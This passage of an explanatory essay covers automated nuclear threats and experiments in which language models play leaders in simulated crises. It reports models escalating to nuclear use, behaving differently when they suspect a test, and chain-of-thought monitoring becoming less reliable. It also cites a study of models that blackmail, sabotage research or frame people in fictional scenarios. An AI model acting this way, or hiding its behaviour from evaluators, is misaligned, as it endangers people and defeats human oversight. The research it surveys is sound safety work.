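| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher with automation | Lower with automation | Over 13 points higher with automation |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher with automation | No significant difference | Higher with automation |
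| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | About 39% either way | About 9 points lower with automation | No significant difference |

In the first experiment, 20% of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed NATO action, compared with 10.9% of those who read about Putin deciding. Even so, between 42% and 47% of each group supported action. For the later experiments, Schwartz and Horowitz cut the sentences that stated whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision, which made the two versions less different.

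The politicians thought an attack equally likely in both versions, but automation still made them less willing to act. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimate when a machine was in charge, or may have thought it would be easier to explain to voters why they had backed down. There were also too few politicians to divide into groups, so each read both versions, and some may have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

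In the first experiment, automation raised the risk people perceived by about the same amount whether NATO acted or held back. By the arithmetic above, that gave them little extra reason to hold back. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident might make a government back down. This makes sense if backing down ends the crisis and Russia then turns the system off, but the danger remains if the system stays on.

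A real government would also have to decide whether to believe that the machine was switched on. Putin could announce an automatic system and secretly keep a way to stop it. The nearest real example is the Soviet system Dead Hand. Once activated, it monitored Soviet territory for signs of a nuclear explosion. If it detected them and couldn't reach the leadership, it passed authority to launch to an officer in a bunker, so a person still made the decision. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes it as a defensive system, meant to guarantee retaliation. The Soviet Union kept it secret during the Cold War, which made it useless as a threat.

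### The freedom to relent

These experiments complicate the argument that machines lack something good decisions need. A threat to launch a suicidal attack can be more believable from a computer than from a leader, because the leader might feel horror at the last moment and hold back, while the computer will disregard the suicidal consequences unless somebody programs it to consider them.

But a leader who can decide not to carry out a threat can also prevent a mistake. On 23 October 1962 Kennedy and his advisers agreed that if the air defences in Cuba shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft, they would bomb the missile site responsible. Four days later a missile shot down a U-2 and killed its pilot, Rudolf Anderson, but Kennedy decided to wait. Soviet officers in Cuba had fired without Moscow's permission, and bombing them would have killed Soviet soldiers just as Khrushchev was deciding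 whether to back down. A machine following the agreed rule would have ordered the strike.

Engineers could let the machine wait for confirmation or let a person override it. Either change would make an accident less likely but give an opponent more reason to hope the threat was empty. Kennedy's restraint did little damage to his credibility because he had not announced the rule. If he had, Khrushchev would have had reason to doubt his next warning.

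Automation could also make it harder to recover from an accident. Ashley Deeks, a law professor, suggests in a brief in Erskine that adversaries may forgive human error more readily than machine error. If so, a government whose machine had fired by mistake would find it harder to convince the other side that it didn't want a war.

Nuclear states rarely need a machine to make their most important threat credible, because most opponents already believe that a country would retaliate for a nuclear attack on its own territory. But a government might need one if it fears that a first strike would kill its leaders before they could order retaliation. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs its own Dead Hand to deter such attacks. Automating a threat like the one over Estonia makes it more credible mainly because a sane leader would probably not carry it out.

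## Experiments with language models in simulated crises

Researchers have begun to test some of these claims by having language models play national leaders in simulated crises. In the best-known experiment, at least one side used nuclear weapons in nearly every game and no model ever made a concession. But OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was tested in three experiments in 2026, and it almost never used nuclear weapons in one and almost always used them in another. The best-known result may therefore be weaker support for keeping machines out of these decisions than it appears.

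### The first experiments, in 2024

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues simulated two weeks of interactions among eight invented countries. They tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, with copies of a single model controlling all eight countries in each simulation. Each day, every country chose from a list of actions ranging from peace talks to a full nuclear attack. The models tended to start arms races and to escalate, often suddenly and unpredictably, though they rarely used nuclear weapons. A version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests used them most readily, and one of the reasons it gave was "We have it! Let's use it."

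Simulations played only by models can't show whether officials would have escalated less. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared people with models in *Human vs. Machine* (2024). They had 214 national security experts work in teams on the American response to a fictional crisis with China, and gave the same crisis to several of OpenAI's models. The options didn't include nuclear weapons. People and models agreed on a good deal, but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices shifted when the scenario changed.

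The researchers also had the models write out the team's discussion before deciding. The imaginary advisers hardly ever disagreed, which the researchers called a "farcical harmony". Telling a model that the players were pacifists, or aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to what it chose, so a staff that used it to play a reckless enemy would have learned very little about how such an enemy might act.

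Aryan Shrivastava and colleagues tested the consistency of five models by describing a military crisis to them, letting them answer in their own words, and measuring how much the answers to the same question differed. All five were inconsistent, and some pairs of answers had almost nothing in common. This was partly because developers normally leave some randomness in how a model picks its words. But when the researchers turned the randomness off, rewording the question without changing its meaning still changed the answers, and for most of the models this had a larger effect than the randomness.

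Developers have since replaced all the models in these experiments, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems, although the problem of consistency persists.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In the most detailed experiment so far, *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One side had more warheads and the other had a much bigger army. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

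On every turn, a model assesses the situation and the opponent, predicts the opponent's next move, and then chooses a signal (what it says it will do) and an action (what it actually does), which needn't match. Both sides decide at the same time and see each other's signal and action only afterwards, so a model can bluff, or build up a reputation over several turns and then exploit it.

There are 30 possible actions. Eight are concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one returns all forces to where they started. Eleven are diplomatic, economic or conventional military moves. The last ten are nuclear, from announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration to destroying the enemy's capital and cities. Each action has a number, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but the models received only written descriptions of the actions.

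Payne also built in accidents. Whenever a side makes a nuclear move, even an announcement, the program has a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with one that is one to three steps higher. The program reports the accident to the side that had it, but shows the opponent only the resulting action.

In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in the area of the fighting. The figure for each model is lower, because a game counts towards the 95% if either player used them.

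| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| All-out nuclear attacks | None | One, deliberate | Two, both accidents |
| Actions that matched the signal | 72% | 50% | 75% |
| Wins against the other models | 8 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 6 of 12 |

The first row may be slightly too high. Payne seems to count every action from the first tactical strike upwards, and two of the higher steps are threats to destroy cities, which a leader could make without having fired anything. He mentions three such cases.

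GPT-5.2 behaved differently when a game had a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every match against the other models. With one, it used them every time and won six matches out of eight. One of those wins was a 15-turn race for mineral deposits in which the side holding more territory at the end would take everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn and won by using nuclear weapons, after writing that their use was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was certain defeat.

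Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from training in which people rate a model's answers and prefer peaceful ones, and that a deadline can overcome this restraint. That is plausible, but the games with deadlines also had more frightening stories. In one, the enemy is about to launch a first strike, and in another it is plotting to overthrow the government. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

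Two of the three all-out attacks were accidents, in which the program raised GPT-5.2's chosen action to the top of the scale. In one game GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning, the step just below all-out war, and in the other it had chosen several tactical strikes that it described as strictly limited to military targets. Gemini made the third attack deliberately, on the fourth turn of the first-strike scenario.

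GPT-5.2 never chose the last step, all-out war, which is somewhat reassuring. But a leader who goes to one step below it, when any nuclear move may escalate further by accident, has already taken an enormous risk with everybody's lives. Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance" relies on this kind of risk, and here the accidental escalation happened twice.

### Predicting the opponent

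Before each move, the models had to predict what the other side would do. This makes the study one of the few tests of whether they can understand an adversary. On Payne's scale, Claude's predictions were off by an average of 85 points, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate the other side's aggression, and Gemini tended to overestimate it.

These figures are hard to interpret because the steps on the scale are very uneven. All the conventional moves lie between 3 and 100, so an error of 85 points could mean mistaking a diplomatic protest for a full-scale invasion. Near the top of the scale, an 85-point error is smaller than the gap between most neighbouring steps. Payne also reports that 66% of Claude's predictions came within 50 points, but predicting a formal protest when the enemy is about to send troops over the border would count as a success on that measure.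 A better test would compare the models' predictions with those of a simple rule, such as expecting the opponent to repeat its last move.

The individual failures are more informative. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11. GPT-5.2 had earlier made a nuclear threat without following through, which Claude interpreted as a sign of weakening resolve. Claude predicted a demonstration explosion, but GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy Claude's cities and won. Gemini made a similar mistake in another game. It predicted a conventional attack because GPT-5.2 had so often done less than it threatened, and GPT-5.2 then ordered nuclear strikes.

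In both cases the prediction was reasonable given the opponent's record. It failed because the opponent was about to lose for good and no longer had a reason to behave as before. A person might have made the same mistake, though someone who had been desperate might have suspected it sooner.

GPT-5.2 also misread Claude. When the stakes were low, Claude usually did what it had announced, but in 70% of its moves around the nuclear threshold it went further than it had announced. Payne thinks this was deliberate, but GPT-5.2 attributed it to poor self-control.

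The models could describe the security dilemma. In one game Claude wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for a first strike, and it pulled back. In another it recognised that the two sides were in a dangerous spiral but still ordered several nuclear strikes, on the grounds that backing down would show its rivals that pressure worked. Holmes and Wheeler's sensibility to the other side's fear requires a leader both to understand that fear and to act on the understanding, and Claude met only the first requirement in the second game.

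### What the rules reward

In 658 decisions, no model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest move any model made was to return all forces to their starting positions, which happened 45 times. Payne finds this puzzling and somewhat alarming, and suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to give in, or that they treat every concession as ruinous to their reputation.

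A simpler explanation is the game's rules. After each turn, the side that took the more forceful action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side that gets far enough ahead wins. If one side makes a concession while the other shells the border, the first loses ground and gets nothing in return. The players have no way to strike a bargain. Khrushchev got two promises in return for withdrawing his missiles, but a model in his position in the game would have had nothing to gain by withdrawing.

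The stories also encourage escalation. In one, allies will desert a leader who backs down. In another, defeat means prison or execution for the leadership, so all options must be considered despite the nuclear taboo. In the first-strike story, failing to attack first "means certain destruction". Nuclear war also carries little penalty in the scoring. It wears down both sides' forces, but the game deducts nothing for dead civilians and treats all-out war as mutual destruction only if both sides choose it on the same turn. A side that launches alone can win outright, which no real leader could expect against an enemy with missile submarines.

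The models escalated in a game where escalating was how to win, so their behaviour is weak evidence that machines lack judgement. Opponents pulled back after only a quarter of the nuclear moves, but pulling back meant losing territory, so this is also weak evidence that nuclear threats fail.

However, the rules can't explain why the models behaved so differently. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played the story about deserting allies, neither went beyond talk of nuclear weapons in 40 turns, even though one was slowly losing. Claude and Gemini escalated to threats to destroy cities in the same story. In the first-strike story against Gemini, which Claude won, Claude began by sending its forces back to their starting positions. It reasoned, much as Petrov did in 1983, that its intelligence was only moderately reliable and that acting on it might start the war it was trying to avoid.

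Leo Keay argues in a RUSI commentary that abstract games like Payne's reveal little about how real wars escalate. He gives his models military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from human war games, and makes them weigh escalation against restraint explicitly. He runs hundreds of versions of a war over Taiwan in 2030 and of a larger war with China and Russia in 2035. In his simulations, sides tend to use nuclear weapons when they are about to lose the conventional war in a region, well before their survival is at stake. Nuclear use usually stays limited, and the most common outcomes are stalemates, pauses and hard bargaining.

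Keay's scenarios are more realistic, but his results may depend heavily on the texts he gave the models, since a model given a doctrine of limited nuclear war will probably wage one in the simulation. He says his exercises with human players pointed to the same threshold for nuclear use. That is better support than the simulations could provide alone, although he designed the exercises too.

### Why the taboo was weak

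Payne gives two explanations for the models' readiness to use tactical nuclear weapons. One is that the models lack fear. The human taboo against using nuclear weapons may rest partly on horror at pictures of Hiroshima, and a model can discuss a nuclear strike without feeling that horror. The other is that the taboo may be weaker than it looks. Nuclear powers have faced only a few crises in which they might have used these weapons, and historians can study only a world in which nobody did after 1945. If leaders had faced as many losing wars as the models did, some might have used nuclear weapons too.

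The argument for human judgement depends on the first explanation. Payne's results fit it only partly, because all three models presumably lack fear to the same extent, yet GPT-5.2 was far more restrained than the others when it had no deadline. Something in its training partly made up for the lack of fear, but that restraint gave way when it faced a deadline. The second explanation has some support from the survey in which half of Americans were willing to bomb an Iranian city to save soldiers' lives.

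The taboo may also have been weak because observing it put the models at a disadvantage in the game. If so, the same models should be much more restrained in a simulation that isn't scored.

### One model, three experiments

For the Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark of August 2026, Jensen and colleagues wrote 151 short scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation, and asked eight language models to recommend an action from a fixed list. They varied which real country was making the decision and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose no escalation, a conventional threat, a conventional attack, a nuclear threat or a nuclear attack.

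The models chose a nuclear option in 8% (Baidu's ERNIE) to 23% (Zhipu's GLM) of their answers. Nearly all of these choices were threats. No model recommended using a nuclear weapon in 2% or more of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

A third experiment produced the opposite result. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) told nine models that they were advising a country called Alpha in the last round of a game against another called Beta. Only Alpha has nuclear weapons, Beta can't retaliate, and launching wins the game at once. GPT-5.2 appears in all three experiments.

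| Experiment | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One question about a real country, with no score | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Long game against an armed rival | 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | Shorter game, defeat final | Every game |
| Touchent | Last round, certain victory, no retaliation | 93% to 100% of runs |

Some of the difference arises because one experiment counted games and another counted answers. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, with two decisions a turn. If each decision independently had a 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, nearly half of the games would include at least one. The large remaining gap between half and 95% is probably due mostly to the rules and the stories.

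These figures therefore depend heavily on the experiment, and none of them is a general rate at which AI chooses nuclear war. People also behave differently in different settings, such as bluffing at poker but telling the truth in court. But a government knows a good deal about how its generals behave outside games and lacks that knowledge about a model.

### The limits of a fixed list

A fixed list of options makes answers easy to count, but it leaves out much of what leaders do in a crisis. Models in the benchmark could not consult an ally, send a private message or ask for more information. Kennedy's solution to the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 combined a blockade, a public promise and a secret one, which would not have fitted any of the five options.

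Jensen and colleagues tested how much the forced choice mattered by adding "None of the above" to a sample of the questions. The models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers, and usually proposed a mixture of the listed options, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. In the arms-control questions, where the only other options were to cooperate or refuse, they chose it in 14 of 24 answers and always proposed cooperating if certain conditions were met. So the forced choice probably distorts the arms-control results badly and the escalation results less. Only one of the alternative proposals had a nuclear element, which suggests that the listed options were not excluding many nuclear plans.

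### Asking the same question twice

The benchmark's most useful finding for a government may be how often the models gave different answers when asked the same question again. A model's five answers all agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions overall, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. For about a quarter of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

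Some of this variation was inevitable because the researchers left the usual randomness on and shuffled the order of the options each time. A staff could also use the variation by asking the same question a hundred times and treating the spread of answers as a sign of how uncertain the model is. But consistent answers are not a sign of good advice. Gemini was the most consistent model and also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

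The models also chose a nuclear option far more often when advising North Korea (31% of answers on average) than when advising the United States (about 10%). This may be reasonable, since a weak state may need nuclear threats more than a strong one does, and Jensen and colleagues avoid calling it bias. Adding sentences to say that the country's survival was in danger and to raise a nuclear strike as an option had less effect. The version about a strategic strike significantly raised the rate for three of the eight models, by at most eight percentage points.

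Touchent posed his problem in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, 30 times in each, and varied how well Alpha was doing. The language should not have mattered, but when the two countries were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of the English runs and 17% of the Japanese ones. When Alpha was already winning, so that a launch would be pointless, it launched in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. When Alpha was losing badly, the language made little difference to Sonnet, but Claude Opus 4.6, a larger model, launched in 90% of the English runs and 43% of the Japanese ones.

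To find out why, Touchent took the case where Alpha was already winning and told Sonnet which language to reason in. This is how often it launched:

| | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Question in English | 93% | 37% |
| Question in Japanese | 80% | 7% |

The language of the reasoning mattered much more than the language of the question. When reasoning in Japanese, Sonnet often brought up the moral cost and the millions of people who would die, although the prompt had mentioned neither. It did this less often in English, in 13 of 30 runs. It launched in only one of those 13, compared with 11 of the other 17. Touchent can't tell whether the moral words caused the restraint or only accompanied it. He suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons reflects more of the memory of the bombings. That seems plausible, although the models almost never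 mentioned Hiroshima.

The top left figure in the table is perhaps the most worrying. Sonnet had launched in 40% of the English runs without any instruction about reasoning. Telling it to do all its thinking in English, which it would presumably have done anyway, raised this to 93%. No official would expect such an instruction to affect nuclear advice.

The language effect isn't general. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs whatever the language. Gemini Pro 3.1 became more cautious in Japanese, but in French and Portuguese it launched every time, even when it was already winning. Claude Opus 4.6 also did the translations, so its word choice might explain some of the effect on the Claude models, but it can't explain the results when the question stayed in English.

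The high launch rates mean less than they seem to. In Touchent's prompt, Alpha's leadership expects to win, and there is no stated reason not to launch. Most people playing a board game would take such an easy win, since nobody would be harmed. The restraint of some models is more striking, because they brought in a consideration that the rules had left out, which defenders of human judgement often say only people do.

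### Models that suspect a test

A model that recognises an experiment may behave differently from one that treats the request as coming from a real president. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic concedes its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

Models behave differently when they think they are being tested. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI systems, edited models' written reasoning to add or remove the thought that they were being tested. The models lied and broke rules less often when the thought was added and more often when it was removed, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*. On that evidence, a model might be more restrained in a simulated crisis than in a real one.

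But models can also do worse when they think they are being tested. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes how OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six models' responses to warnings in a safety test and in similar real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The models wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested in 57% to 84% of the test cases, compared with 5% to 24% of the real ones. Results depended on what a model thought the test was for. A model succeeded 61% of the time when it guessed correctly that the researchers wanted it to heed warnings, but only 23% of the time when it thought they wanted it to ignore planted instructions.

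Touchent's models competed with Beta for a mineral called "oranium", so they had good reason to conclude that they were in a game and were expected to play it well. Touchent chose the board-game framing partly because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when he asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. Those refusals may be a better guide to how the models would respond to a real request than their play in the game. On the other hand, a model that took Payne's crises for a safety test might have held back, in which case his figures would understate the danger.

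Hsu and Arnesen could check their test against records of real use, but nobody can do that for nuclear war. Researchers could at least look for signs that Payne's models suspected a test in the 780,000 words of reasoning they produced, and see whether the models that voiced suspicion were more or less aggressive. That may get harder, though. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Monitors rely partly on the text in which a system plans its actions. A model may also suspect a test without writing it down.

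### Comparisons with people

Only one of the crisis experiments, by Lamparth and colleagues, gave human players the same problem as the models. The experiments by Payne, Touchent, and Jensen and colleagues had no human comparison, so their results can't show that a machine is more dangerous than the person it would replace. The best substitute is probably Reid Pauly's study of declassified American war games, *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018). Pauly found that the officials and officers who took part were generally very reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even when the game gave them military reasons to. This is decent evidence that people are more restrained than the models in Payne's deadline games, but the players Pauly studied had no territory score to maximise and knew their colleagues were watching.

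Machines have done much better in trials of ordinary military planning. In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of experiments called DASH, in which commercial software and human teams worked on the same problems, such as which aircraft and weapons to send against a target. After one experiment, a general said the software had been far faster than the people, but not all of its plans would have worked. In a later experiment, the Air Force judged 97% of the best software's plans workable, compared with 48% of the plans that human teams produced in about 19 minutes.

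A gap of that size is hard to dismiss, even though the Air Force evaluated its own trial and the human teams worked under time pressure without the software's help. It also fits Goldfarb and Lindsay's expectation that machines will do best where the goal is clear and the data are good. An expert can check whether an aircraft has enough fuel to reach its target, but not whether threatening a nuclear strike over Taiwan would make China back down.

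The trials and the crisis games therefore measure different abilities, and good results in one are weak evidence of ability in the other. Jensen and colleagues want experts to respond to the same scenarios as their models, which would show for the first time how often people contradict themselves on such questions. They expect the experts to disagree sharply with each other, so there would still be no agreed answers for scoring the models.

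## Attempts to give machines human-like judgement

A government can fix payoffs in advance only if it can state them, and leaders often can't. Engineers have tried to solve this by having machines learn values from what people choose, say or write. The results can closely resemble judgement, but when the people who supplied the values disagree, it is hard to tell whether that judgement is good.

### Working backwards from choices

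In reinforcement learning, a designer gives a program a reward, such as points in a game, and the program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program starts with a record of what a person did in various situations and searches for a reward that would explain those choices, on the assumption that the person was choosing well by their own standards. It then uses that reward to plan in new situations. Researchers usually judge the result by whether it predicts choices that they kept out of the training data.

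The main difficulty is that many different rewards can explain the same behaviour, as Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). Even a reward of zero for everything fits, since a person who cares about nothing has no reason to act differently.

Suppose a program studies an officer who decides whether to approve air strikes. He approves a strike if its military value is still above zero after he subtracts points for civilian deaths. He may subtract two points for every civilian the strike would kill, or only for those whose deaths the press would report.

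| Strike | Military value | Civilian deaths | Deaths reported | Total if he counts all deaths | Total if he counts reported deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past, approved | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Past, approved | 10 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Past, refused | 10 | 8 | 8 | −6 | −6 |
| New, in a remote valley | 10 | 8 | 0 | −6 | 10 |

Both value systems fit all three past decisions, but a machine with the first would refuse the new strike and a machine with the second would approve it. A thousand more decisions from the same city wouldn't help tell them apart if reporters were always there. An engineer could ask the officer about a strike with no witnesses, but only if she had thought that the press might explain his decisions, and he might not answer honestly.

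The method also has trouble accounting for human error. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that a person's behaviour alone isn't enough to distinguish what he wants from the mistakes he makes in pursuing it. An officer who approves a strike that kills many civilians may care little about them, or he may have been too tired to read the file.

American nuclear restraint since 1945 is just as ambiguous. Horror, fear of retaliation and the lack of a bad enough crisis would each explain it. But these explanations predict different decisions in a worse crisis, and a machine can't learn from the record which is right.

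### Training on preferences

Language model developers mostly rely on a related method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers and pick the better one. A second network, the preference model, learns to score answers in a way that fits those choices. In the usual formula, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. If A scores two points higher than B, about 88% of comparisons should favour A. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly.

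This works well for politeness and clear explanations, where most people agree. But suppose 60 out of 100 officers would wait in some crisis and 40 would strike. The preference model scores waiting about 0.4 points higher than striking, just as it would if every officer were unsure and leaned slightly towards waiting. A language model trained hard enough to maximise the score will recommend waiting nearly every time, even though 40 of the officers would strike. The officers also rate advice on how it reads, since nobody can show them how the war would have turned out.

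### Imitating a trusted medic

DARPA's In the Moment programme is designed for difficult decisions where people disagree about the right outcome. When DARPA (2022) announced it, the programme's manager, Matt Turek, explained that conventional tests of AI require such agreement. Its first case was battlefield triage, the choice of which casualties to treat first. According to DARPA (2023), Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research would build the AI systems, and a separate contractor, CACI, would design and run the evaluation.

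The researchers describe a medic by a few attributes. One is merit focus, which is how much the medic prioritizes patients based on their moral responsibility for what happened. An AI system given a medic's profile is supposed to decide as that medic would.

Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, tested an early version on 62 written scenarios covering six attributes. Each scenario's writer labelled its possible answers as high or low in an attribute. For example, to get decisions high in fairness, the researchers told a model five times to decide as a very fair person and five times as an unfair one. They counted each choice in the first five runs as a vote for that answer and each choice in the other five as a vote against it. Without these instructions, Meta's Llama 2 matched the target about half the time. With them, it matched 83% of the high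 targets and 86% of the low ones. Another model, Falcon, hardly improved, and both models are small and old by now.

In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), a thief and the person who tried to stop him both need treatment, and the thief is worse hurt. A model given no particular value to weigh chose to treat the thief first. When the researchers told it to give weight to moral desert, it chose the other patient because he had more "moral merit".

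Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes a later design in which the language model rates how strongly each option expresses each attribute, instead of choosing an option itself. Simple arithmetic then picks the option whose ratings are nearest the medic's profile. If a medic's merit focus is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the options rate 0.8 and 0.1, the system picks the first.

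An accurate profile of the medic turned out to be hard to build. Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, estimate that it takes 30 to 50 dilemmas per person for each scenario. They record each attribute as a spread of answers rather than a single number, because the same value can lead a person to different choices. For example, a medic who wants to save as many lives as possible may start with the patients most likely to survive, then turn to the most critical once enough of the others are safe.

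In their experiment, 32 medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics answered about 12 dilemmas per attribute. The participants did not significantly prefer decision-makers who resembled them. A revised experiment found the expected effect for the number of lives saved but not for patients' later quality of life. When the researchers rescored the same data with a new method, the effect appeared for both attributes. That is encouraging, but being able to choose the scoring method after seeing the data makes a positive result easier to get, so a new experiment would be better evidence.

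The strongest results come from *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, in which McVay, de Visser and colleagues tested 64 military medical staff, mostly combat medics. When forced to choose, participants preferred an AI system matched to them over an unmatched one 85% of the time, which equals the programme's target for its second phase, up from 60% in the first. The link between similarity and trust was real but weak, with a correlation of about 0.23, so similarity accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in trust ratings. The attribute tests also predicted some of what participants did in a freer virtual-reality version, such as the order in which they treated casualties.

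Britain ran its own trials with DARPA's methods in October 2025, at barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton. According to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, which gives no results, participants learned only afterwards that the "medic" they were judging was an AI system. Cohn and colleagues also kept this from their participants. Withholding it makes the test of similarity cleaner, but medics may be less willing to hand over casualties to something they know is a machine.

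### Agreement is not correctness

These studies measure a system's success by how closely it matches a target. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) defines the correct choice as the one whose labels are closest to the chosen profile. If one medic would treat a thief before his victim and another would treat the victim first, a system can score 100% by matching either medic. At most one of the medics can be right, and the score doesn't show which.

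The programme has published surprisingly little about how much trusted experts disagree. Its early pilot had ten participants, who seemed to fall into distinct styles, but five of them had no medical training. *An Approach for Visualizing Comparison of Human and AI Decision-Making*, by Phillips, Tanaka and Woods, presents only synthetic approximations of the real answers.

Better figures come from outside the programme. *An inter-rater reliability study of a modified version of SATS* had ambulance nurses sort written cases by urgency using a common scale. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, they scored 0.60, and only 0.47 when the levels were merged into urgent and not urgent. Studies of other triage systems have found 0.68 to 0.78. The nurses' years of experience did not visibly affect the levels they chose. The scale was meant to make them agree,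 so disagreement over thieves and victims is presumably worse.

Researchers have the same problem when they test AI triage in civilian medicine. Every study in the review *Challenges in evaluating the accuracy of AI-containing digital triage systems* took the opinions of selected clinicians as the right answers, although clinicians' opinions vary a lot. This also favours the clinicians, because any machine answer that differs from theirs is counted as wrong.

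A system that faithfully copies a person's judgement can even act unlawfully. Another of the programme's attributes is affiliation focus, the tendency to favour patients from one's own unit. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to decide the order of treatment. A system that treats a lightly wounded comrade before a dying enemy breaks that rule, but it would still score well with a medic who does the same.

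Agreement with a human decision-maker is a reasonable goal when a decision depends on values. The person with authority to make the decision should have a delegate who shares those values, and a machine should not overrule an elected president on how much a city is worth. But an expert's choices also contain factual errors. A medic who wrongly thinks a chest wound is harmless will treat that patient last, and a system trained to match his choices may learn the error along with his values.

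The choice of which expert the machine copies also matters a great deal. In October 1962, a system matched to General Curtis LeMay, the air force chief, would have bombed Cuba, while one matched to Kennedy would not have. A leader who picks the system he trusts most will probably pick one that agrees with him, and so lose the objections a good adviser would raise.

### Training on written principles

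A developer can write down how a model should behave and train the model on that description, instead of having it copy anybody. Anthropic's constitution sets out how Claude should act and why. The company trains Claude on documents about the constitution, stories of AI systems that act in its spirit, and conversations that a model has rewritten to fit it.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of training on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. They put the model in fictional situations where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime, and counted how often it did so.

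| Extra training | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples that also reason about ethics | About 3% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | About 1% |

Choosing the examples by a preference model's scores gave an even worse result than the one in the second row. Kutasov and colleagues think this was because the scores from the preference model of the time were a poor measure of how an AI system should behave in such situations.

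The last row is surprising because in that training the user has the dilemma and the model only gives advice, yet the model then behaved better when it had to act itself. The researchers needed about 28 times as much text to get the same result from examples that resembled the test. When they skipped the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit the constitution, misbehaviour rose back to 19%. The model seems to have learned from the quality of the reasons, since training on the correct action alone had so little effect.

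That does address the complaint that machines can only copy past decisions. But principles can conflict. Written instructions to protect civilians and obey lawful orders don't settle what a model should do when a lawful order will kill civilians. A model may also learn to recite principles without holding them. Kutasov and colleagues found that models' behaviour improved as their scores for reciting the constitution rose, which is reassuring, but the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think.

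A defence ministry that wanted its own version would have to write down when using nuclear weapons is justified. Most nuclear states are deliberately vague about this, so that adversaries can't work out what they could do without provoking a nuclear response.

### Playing a leader

The simplest method requires no additional training. A user tells a language model that it is the president of a certain country, perhaps adds speeches and a biography, and asks what it would do. The New York Times reported in January 2025 that the CIA had built a tool that lets analysts question virtual versions of foreign leaders.

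Models can imitate cooperative people rather well. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues gave a model the transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. The model reproduced participants' answers to a long social survey 85% as accurately as the participants themselves did when they retook it two weeks later. This is a good measure because it allows for people's own inconsistency.

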